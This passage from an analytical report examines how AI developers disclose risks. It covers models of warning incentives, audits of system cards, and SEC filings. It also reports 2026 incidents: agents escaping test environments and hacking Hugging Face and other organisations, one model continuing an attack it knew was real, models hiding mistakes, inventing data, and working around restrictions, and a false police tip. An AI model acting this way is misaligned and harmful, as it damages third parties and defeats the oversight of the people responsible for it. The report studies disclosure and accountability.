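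In the model, fear of a race keeps many laboratories from warning the public. Only 24% of laboratories with dangerous findings warn, compared with 40% if the rival never reacted. A less advanced laboratory that would have to spend 2.5 on a warning publishes it, while an advanced laboratory with the same evidence and the same expense stays silent.

The prediction that advanced laboratories warn less often holds only if they have more to lose and no more to gain. If a frightening announcement also attracts customers and investors, as the marketing remark implies, a laboratory with a more impressive model may gain more from it and so might warn more often. Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it could discourage the rival from trying.

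### Rewarding warnings or making them confidential

A government could encourage warnings with a subsidy. If the subsidy raises b from 4 to 5, the share of laboratories that warn in this example rises from 24% to 30%, but the rival accelerates after 62.5% of warnings instead of 50%. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, because the subsidy encourages more of them to warn while the rival's more frequent acceleration deters just enough of them to keep the proportion the same. An official who examined only the number and technical quality of the warnings would not see that the rival was accelerating more often.

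Whether the subsidy makes people safer depends on how much a warning reduces risk. Suppose that defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that accelerates adds 5. Before the subsidy, the average warning reduces the risk by half a point (3 − 0.5 × 5). With the subsidy, it increases the risk by about an eighth of a point (0.625 × 5 − 3).

Small subsidies can still help. In Ding's numerical example, voluntary warnings without a reward cut the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points. A subsidy of about 1.7 nearly doubles that reduction, to 0.039 points, but a subsidy of 3.25 shrinks it to 0.024. A subsidy of 6.25 makes accidents more likely than if nobody could warn at all.

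Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce accident risk on average when laboratories get no outside reward for issuing them. A laboratory whose only benefit is a lower chance of a shared accident would not issue a warning, and risk losing its lead, if it expected the warning to cause a race that made the accident more likely. The proof does not apply if the laboratory benefits from publicity, or if a race endangers people whose losses the laboratory doesn't bear, and both seem likely in AI.

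A laboratory could instead warn defenders confidentially, so that its rival learns nothing. Suppose a confidential report is worth 3.6 to the laboratory instead of 4, because it reaches fewer defenders. Less advanced laboratories still warn publicly, while advanced ones split their reports between public and confidential. The rival accelerates after only 10% of public warnings, because at that rate an advanced laboratory's expected loss from going public (0.1 × 4) equals the extra 0.4 it gains by reaching more defenders. The share of laboratories that report, publicly or confidentially, rises from 24% to about 37%.

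Half of the public warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so this change would also be hard to detect from published reports alone. The result holds only if the confidential channel never leaks and its reports reach enough defenders to be useful. If a vulnerability affects millions of small businesses, a private warning to a few large companies may leave most of those businesses exposed.

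### Predictions that data could test

The models predict when companies will stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell's model implies that a rule forcing companies to publish test results, without requiring any tests, will reduce voluntary testing. To check this, researchers would need to count the tests companies started before and after such a rule, including unpublished ones. A fall in published results would not be enough evidence, because companies might be hiding more of them. The repair example suggests that testing would fall mainly for problems that are expensive to fix.

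Researchers could also study how buyers interpret silence. If unravelling works, omitting a cheap, familiar benchmark should reduce a developer's sales more than omitting an expensive human trial, after controlling for model quality. If customers ignore both omissions, developers have little reason to publish a bad score. Researchers could also compare countries or products with different liability rules, though this would be harder. The theory predicts that disclosure rules will affect testing less where strict liability covers all victims and companies can afford to pay.

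Companies may aim some voluntary disclosure at lawmakers instead of customers. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, find that firms disclose more when regulators threaten stricter rules, but mostly just enough to prevent those rules. If AI developers behave this way, their system cards should grow when a serious bill is under discussion and stop improving once it fails. Researchers could do a first check by comparing dated versions of the cards with the history of each bill.

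Testing Ding's predictions requires private records. One prediction is that voluntary warnings come from advanced laboratories less often than dangerous findings do. An outside body would have to keep a confidential log of every dangerous finding, published or not, and compare it with the public warnings. Another is that rivals speed up after a warning. Researchers would have to compare a rival's training and release dates with its schedule before the warning, and separate faster research from extra help for defenders. OpenAI's response to the Mythos announcement would be a natural case to examine if the company shared those schedules with an independent researcher.

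Medical devices provide some evidence about how companies react to bad news about competitors' products. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for certain devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%, mainly because companies learned about problems with competitors' products, not because they could no longer hide their own. Ding's model predicts the opposite, an acceleration. However, the device reports revealed only faults, while the Mythos warning also suggested that a competitor had made a breakthrough. An AI developer may therefore have less to fear from a rival's response when it publishes an ordinary flaw than when it announces a dangerous new ability.

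## What published reports and securities filings leave out

Economic models can predict when a company will stay silent, but finding out how often companies do so requires reading what they publish. Researchers have examined two kinds of document. Developers describe their models in system cards, technical reports and blog posts, mostly by choice. Companies listed in the United States must also warn investors about important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

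### Seven kinds of social impact in 186 reports

Besides conducting interviews, Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside those of other companies. The researchers searched developers' websites for technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases, and counted results published in any of them.

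The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 in each of the seven base-level categories. A report with nothing about unequal performance would score 0, one stating only that quality may vary by language would score 1, and one giving the model's accuracy in Yoruba would score 2. To score 3, the report would also have to explain the test well enough for readers to understand the result. For environmental and financial costs, they also gave credit for details such as hardware and resource use.

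The table combines their quarterly averages for the release reports into yearly ones.

| Category | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38 models) | 2024 (74 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Disparate performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
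| Privacy and data protection | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting declined the most, from the most detailed category in 2022 to one of the least detailed in 2025. Part of the decline could come from a change in which developers released models, since the 2022 figure is based on only 17 models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines in reporting across successive models from the same developer. Meta gave strong accounts of its bias tests for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned bias testing only vaguely for its most recent model. Reports by Google and Anthropic followed a similar trend.

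Scores partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, when the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, the highest since early 2024. Bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and privacy from 0 to 0.64, but environmental reporting fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18, and labour stayed at 0. It is too early to call the recovery a change of direction, because developers released only 11 of the models in that quarter. One report scoring 3 in every category instead of 0 would have raised the overall average by 0.27.

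Developers mentioned data and moderation labour in just 15 of the 186 reports, or 8.06%. Outsiders wrote almost nothing about it either.

### How much better outsiders do

Across all the sources, first-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The release reports alone averaged about 0.56, so the first-party figure apparently also includes results that developers published later.

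Reuel and colleagues' search method exaggerates this gap. For third-party work, they searched for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a category, kept only peer-reviewed papers, and added leaderboards from separate searches. A paper found this way nearly always contains an evaluation, and peer reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. The researchers included release reports because a developer had released a model, whether or not the developer had evaluated anything. They also cannot have given each third-party paper a 0 in every category it did not cover, because the third-party average is too high.

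Developers averaged only 0.12 in the labour category across 186 reports. Most of that shortfall came from the 171 reports that didn't mention the subject and so scored zero. The other 15 averaged about 1.5, halfway between a vague statement and a concrete result. Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that accounted for differences between developers, countries and years, and the gap remained in all seven categories, but the regression can't correct for how they chose the papers.

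The scores are therefore strong evidence that developers often leave social impact out of their release documents, but weaker evidence that outsiders do better work when both study the same effect. Customers can't rely on outsiders to fill every gap, because most outside studies concern popular American models, followed by Chinese ones.

None of these scores measures how good an evaluation is. A developer could earn a 3 by fully describing a bias test that compared only men and women, even though the test would miss worse results for, say, older Black women. An excellent study of ten groups might earn a 2 because the developer published the error rates in one line. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for organising published test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence that their evaluations are good.

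Readers may be unable to check even a detailed report. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that some headline results depended on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or model settings that outsiders could not use. Simula considered this common in the industry. It also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about whether its models had seen test answers during training.

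### Transparency scores since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more subjects, including training data, the model itself and how people use it. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score each company on 100 indicators. In December 2025, the average score for 13 companies was 41, down 17 points from 2024 but 4 points above 2023 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

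Greater secrecy may explain only part of the 17-point drop in the average score over the year. The researchers also replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those companies, the average would have been about 50. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and could have missed something.

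Comparing companies within each year avoids some of these problems, because all companies faced the same indicators that year. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but fifth and sixth in 2025. AI21 Labs and Anthropic moved from fourth and fifth to first and second. Tougher indicators alone would not obviously reverse the order.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the 13 companies share little or no information about the environmental or societal impact of their models. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. IBM's score supports this, since a large company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and remain in business. But customers may influence those priorities. The four companies that sell to businesses averaged about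 five times as many points as the other nine on data, labour and other matters that precede a model's release. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, though it is hard to rule out other explanations with only four companies.

### Audits from 2026

More recent audits cover narrower subjects and show little sign of general improvement in disclosure. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored what developers disclose about pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Its 41 entries averaged 8.9 points out of 24. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek scored 6 for three entries in a row, then fell to 5, 4 and 3.

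An audit based only on model cards can get the direction of change wrong. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what developers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing and found 40 large changes between releases. Only 21 were visible from the cards alone: 14 declines and 7 improvements. Of the other 19, 13 were improvements. Some of the apparent decline in disclosure in card-only studies may therefore come from developers moving information to other documents. Reuel and colleagues searched more widely, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem.

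*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared the wording of cards for models that anyone can download. The cards resembled those of other models from the same developer, and popularity made little difference. Developers therefore do not appear to write fuller cards for models that might affect more people. A hospital choosing a widely used model can't assume that its card will be more informative than that of an obscure one.

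Agents have even less documentation of their own. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in the AI Agent Index had their own system cards. For most of the others, developers relied on documents about the underlying model, which may not cover the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations for only four of the 13 agents that the index classed as having frontier levels of autonomy.

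Graders can also confuse a lack of information with a lack of safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey. All three companies with an F had declined to answer the survey, as had Alibaba, so their grades may partly reflect a lack of information about their practices. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. Such a body may not exist, or the company may have one that it hasn't described.

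### What counts as material to an investor

Securities filings carry more legal weight than system cards because a company can be liable for misleading investors. Listed companies describe their main risks in an annual report, update them each quarter, and file shorter reports after certain important events. The rules require them to disclose only material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

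Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the company sees a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 million to settle the resulting lawsuits, an expected cost of $5 million. Investors would want to know about that risk if the company made $20 million a year in profit. For a company that makes $100 billion a year, $5 million is about half an hour's profit. The small company would probably have to disclose the risk and the large one probably would not, even though the patients suffered the same harm.

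*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, and many of their warnings were generic. Investors who read that AI "could produce inaccurate results" learn little about whether the company's own product has already done so.

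### Incidents that never reach the filings

Two studies from late 2026 compared such warnings with actual events. The first, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. The researchers could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

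Companies specifically identified only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, they reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For another 278, their filings contained only generic language about the same kind of technology or harm. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice, for example, a general passage about chatbots would count even if it never mentioned errors. The generic language covered both the technology and the harm in only 84 of these 278 cases. The researchers found nothing relevant for the remaining 22 incidents.

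The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

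Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that companies had apparently not disclosed. They found no missed disclosures, although with a sample of that size they could still have overlooked up to about 7%. They stress that an incident missing from the filings may have been immaterial, or the company may have discussed it on an earnings call or its own website. A company that left an incident in the database out of its filings did not necessarily break the law.

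The second study, *Whose Risks Count?*, checked only whether a company had disclosed the same type of risk, even if it never mentioned the incident. It sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types, such as security vulnerabilities, discrimination and harm to the information ecosystem. Filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. AI models did most of the sorting, and a human coder agreed closely with them on samples.

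In half of the incidents (950), the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. In another 845, it disclosed the risk type both before and after. Companies started disclosing the risk type after only 99 incidents, and stopped disclosing it after 7 others.

The two studies give very different totals because they use different standards for what counts as a disclosure. Their samples of incidents and companies also differ, so the percentages below are only roughly comparable.

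| What the company has to disclose | Share of incidents that qualify | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The technology or the kind of harm | 93% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| Any harm from AI | 74% | *Whose Risks Count?* |
| The same type of risk | 50% | *Whose Risks Count?* |
| Both the technology and the kind of harm, or a legal consequence of the incident | 30% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The incident itself | 1.3% | Chincholikar and Chawla |

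The studies nearly agree under the strictest standard, since *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies themselves reported 1.7% of the incidents it examined. Investors can learn from the filings that AI might cause problems, but usually not which problems it has already caused.

### Harms that nobody can bill to the company

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what *Whose Risks Count?* calls social system harms. These include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power.

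In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after the changes.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To test for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. Chance alone would have produced an earlier warning for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also appeared within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it does not only reflect differences between companies.

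Disclosure has improved for some harms to people. The share of all incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For representational harms, such as discriminatory or toxic output, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% afterwards. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%. *Whose Risks Count?* suggests that companies disclose a harm once somebody can hold them responsible for it. People who suffer discrimination can complain or sue, but nobody has an obvious claim for a general decline in news quality.

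This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers observed only disclosures, not costs, so companies may have lost money through social harms without reporting it. The increase in warnings also began soon after ChatGPT's release, when investors and lawmakers were paying much more attention to AI. More warnings do not mean that companies learn from each incident, since companies that had already disclosed the risk left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only an unspecific revision after another 44%.

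Both studies also miss many leading developers, because private companies don't file these reports. In the data behind *Whose Risks Count?*, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents in that data, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC.

### Requiring companies to disclose harm to others

American securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, a standard called financial materiality. Its defenders argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, and so becomes material anyway. Under impact materiality, a company would disclose the harm it does to others even when that harm costs it nothing. Double materiality combines the two standards, and the European Union already applies it to sustainability reports, although none of the ten topics in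 the reporting standards is specifically about AI.

The difference would matter if a developer found that its product was reducing the hiring of trainees. The trainees are not its customers and would struggle to sue, while employers might buy more of the product because it saves them wages. Under financial materiality, the developer could leave the finding out unless it expected a new tax, a boycott or some other cost. Under double materiality, it would have to report a serious effect on the trainees regardless of the effect on its profits.

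*Whose Risks Count?* argues that its results support adding impact materiality to the standard for securities disclosures. One objection is that securities filings exist to protect investors, and AI laws should protect everybody else. The researchers reply that the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, whom securities filings could inform. They also suggest that authorities could fine companies for harming the public, which would make those harms matter to investors under the existing standard.

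Under double materiality, companies would still judge which harms are serious. *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that companies reporting under the European rules are less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. The social harms missing from American filings could therefore be missing from the new reports too. Companies would also have to know about a harm before they could report it. A duty to publish might discourage them from studying trainee hiring, as Polinsky and Shavell's model implies.

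*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more modest change, which draws on the SEC's 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. The SEC would define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. Companies would then have less room to decide that a serious failure was too small to mention. But the test would still be what matters to investors, so Alphabet would probably not have to report lost traffic at Turkish news sites.

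### Why a result might be missing

Between 2019 and 2020, auditors examined a model that a Latin American country used to identify children at risk. They found systematic disparities in its results, and that it directed caseworkers towards children who resembled those in past official caseloads, who were not necessarily the children in the greatest danger. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The findings are public only because the auditors summarised them in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026).

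Until then, a researcher scoring public documents on Reuel and colleagues' scale would have given this system a 0 for disparate performance, the same score as a system that nobody had ever tested. Document audits can show that a result is missing, but not whether the developer never measured it or chose to withhold it.

When a report omits information, the developer may have withheld it or never collected it, and sometimes one explanation is more likely than the other. A developer's accounts should show what it pays the contractors who supply data workers, so it probably has that figure. The accounts would not show whether anybody asked those workers about their mental health, so that information may never have been collected. An audit of documents would record both gaps as missing information about labour.

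With securities filings, the company may also have had no legal duty to disclose. Alphabet might have seen the fall in traffic to Turkish news sites in its own records and judged it immaterial. It is equally possible that nobody at the company checked. The filings would look the same in either case, and both omissions could be lawful.

An outsider would need the company's internal records to tell these explanations apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the word "auditing" for assessments that use deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor with such access could check the tests a company started against the results it published. For securities filings, the auditor would also need to see who decided that an incident was immaterial and what that person knew at the time.

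## What followed when AI failures became public

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of failures in their own testing. Some include when staff noticed a problem and whom they told, details that system cards and securities filings rarely contain. Because official inquiries and lawsuits soon followed, the dates can help show whether candor hurt the companies.

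### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The victim of the first failure announced it before the developer did. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. It did not know whose agent was responsible, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done it. The company had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off, and the models had left the test environment to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers.

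OpenAI's later technical report shows that staff had seen warning signs for two months. In May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led responders to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the affected system, and the next day it told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

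OpenAI still had not connected the two events on 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July started the investigation that linked them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

By this account, OpenAI published within about a day of learning what its agents had done. The longer delay came earlier, when staff had pieces of the evidence but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It wrote this chronology itself, but the admission about 27 June is unflattering, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

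OpenAI's first announcement did not say what data the agents reached or how long they had access, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven-bullet update, and reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more.

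OpenAI also said in the announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Reuters then reported that OpenAI had taken several days to connect its agent to the attack. OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Its technical report later gave the same dates for the intrusion and put the discovery a week after the intrusion ended.

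### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar problems. On 23 July its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

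Anthropic had the records for about three months before it examined them closely enough to find the incidents, and then took six days to publish what it found. The three-month delay was a failure of measurement rather than disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's, because nobody outside the company appears to have been close to discovering the incidents.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. It had told the models that they had no internet access when they did, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. However, it also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and had continued the attack. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to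 all the transcripts.

### Six more cases and a set of deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases and a procedure for reporting similar ones in future. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data and uploaded files to public websites. One model used an access key accidentally left exposed online. The earliest case dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it. According to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026), all six came from training or from unreleased research models.

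Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders.

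An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall into the slowest group. The six- and twelve-day targets therefore apply mainly to cases in which outsiders have less at stake. The longer delay can be justified, since a victim may need time to close a security hole before attackers read about it. OpenAI can also issue an early notice while it investigates. But the procedure depends on somebody flagging the case, and an employee might hesitate to appeal after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff within about two weeks of announcing the procedure.

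Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. Chen attributed the incidents partly to models improving faster than expected and partly to weak internal controls. Many security experts put more weight on the weak controls and said basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents.

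### The false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its report two days later. The police then found the tip, which nobody had forwarded to them, in the site's spam.

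The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The full interval was 81 days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) does not say when Anthropic's staff discovered the tip, so a reader can't tell how much of the delay passed before they noticed it and how much after.

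Anthropic's earlier searches could easily have missed the Haiku 4.5 case. The July review covered only cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a wider review of models before release, which searched for cases in which they had escaped their test environment or exploited a fault in its settings. But Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and had permission to use the web.

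Anthropic's October report also covered forms a model had submitted to another government website. The company said most of the behaviour in the report was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training, had notified each agency involved and had briefed the White House.

### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September, two weeks after OpenAI's six reports, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The reports do not appear to have prompted the inquiry. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it had begun before OpenAI's disclosure in July, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, place its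 start before the Hugging Face incident.

The FTC has not explained why it started its investigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the first reports did not list every company involved or describe the conduct under investigation. By October, however, the agency was clearly interested in the incidents. On the 14th, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that it can use before deciding whether to sue.

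A spokesperson confirmed that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to make executives testify. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

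The European inquiry came after the disclosures. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported it on 14 October. According to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that reached the internet and broke into other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

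The Commission may not have the power to act. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on the market. If that exemption applies to these tests, a company could face tighter rules for a chatbot on sale than for a more capable model in its laboratory.

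### Whether candour was punished

A company's candour can be blamed for an inquiry only if the inquiry began after the disclosure and would not have happened without it. The official and legal steps taken in 2026 vary a good deal on both points.

| Step | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Began before OpenAI's July disclosure | Consumer protection, with questions about incidents by October |
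| Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI | 28 September | Allegedly inadequate safety measures |
| Public interest group's lawsuit against OpenAI | 29 September | The Hugging Face breach |
| Federal order to report and fix incidents immediately | October, after Anthropic's report | AI models' behaviour on government systems |
| Eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI | 14 October | Alleged misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety for users, including children |
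| European Commission's questions | October, after both companies' disclosures | Intrusions into other organisations |

OpenAI's July announcement is a poor test of the claim because the company had little chance of keeping its role secret. Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The public interest group might well have sued even if OpenAI had waited for someone else to identify it.

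The unwelcome publicity that preceded Florida's request came from a news report. Walker writes that the attorney general cited a 26 September Axios story about tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some not previously public, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating. A company could reasonably conclude from this case that it should disclose incidents before a journalist finds them.

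The best evidence for the claim comes from Anthropic. Two of the three organisations its models had attacked did not know about the attacks until Anthropic told them, and the Philadelphia police would probably never have looked for the false tip. If the company had said nothing and nobody had leaked the story, it would have avoided the police criticism and the Commission would have had less to ask about. Companies will presumably remember this when they decide whether to disclose the next unnoticed incident.

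But the Philadelphia police also complained about the false information itself and about how long Anthropic took to disclose it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, responded to the same report by telling the whole industry to report incidents immediately. That order presses companies to disclose faster, and it applies equally to those that have published nothing.

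The consequences so far have also been mostly procedural. Answering a 50-page demand takes lawyers and executives away from other work, and it may uncover documents that lead to a lawsuit. As of early December, though, the Commission had not opened a formal case. If it eventually fines a company based mainly on facts the company volunteered, the claim will be much stronger.

Disclosure can also make people suspicious of a company's motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI kept an earlier report about a misbehaving internal model off its official account because it feared people would see the report as self-promotion. The newsletter praised the report as candid and thought the fear plausible.

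### Companies that said less

The FTC says its inquiry covers other AI companies, so staying silent did not guarantee that a company would avoid it. The inquiry even includes METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR may only have to supply information, but other evaluators could become more reluctant to do such work if it brings them legal bills.

Known enforcement has nevertheless focused on the two companies that disclosed the most. OpenAI and Anthropic received both the October subpoenas and the Commission's questions. They are also two of the most prominent AI developers, so officials might have chosen them anyway. A fair comparison would need a similar company that had comparable incidents but did not disclose them, and outsiders can't identify such a company.

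Another developer may have had no such incidents, or may never have looked for them. Anthropic found its three only by searching more than 141,000 runs, and urged other laboratories to do the same. A developer that did not search could truthfully tell investigators that it knew of no intrusions. Companies that disclosed nothing may therefore have benefited more from not measuring than from hiding what they knew.

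### How an internal finding can hurt a company in court

A product maker can be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew or should have known about. An internal finding that predates the harm, such as a memo about a model's wrong answers in Yoruba, is strong evidence that the maker knew. It can also support punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant that consciously disregarded a serious risk.

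OpenAI's technical report shows how lawyers could use such evidence. Someone suing over the Hugging Face breach could cite the 27 June decision not to stop the test as evidence that the company had notice. OpenAI could reply that the people involved did not yet understand the danger, and that its agents later used a different flaw that nobody knew about. Both sides would have less evidence without the dated record.

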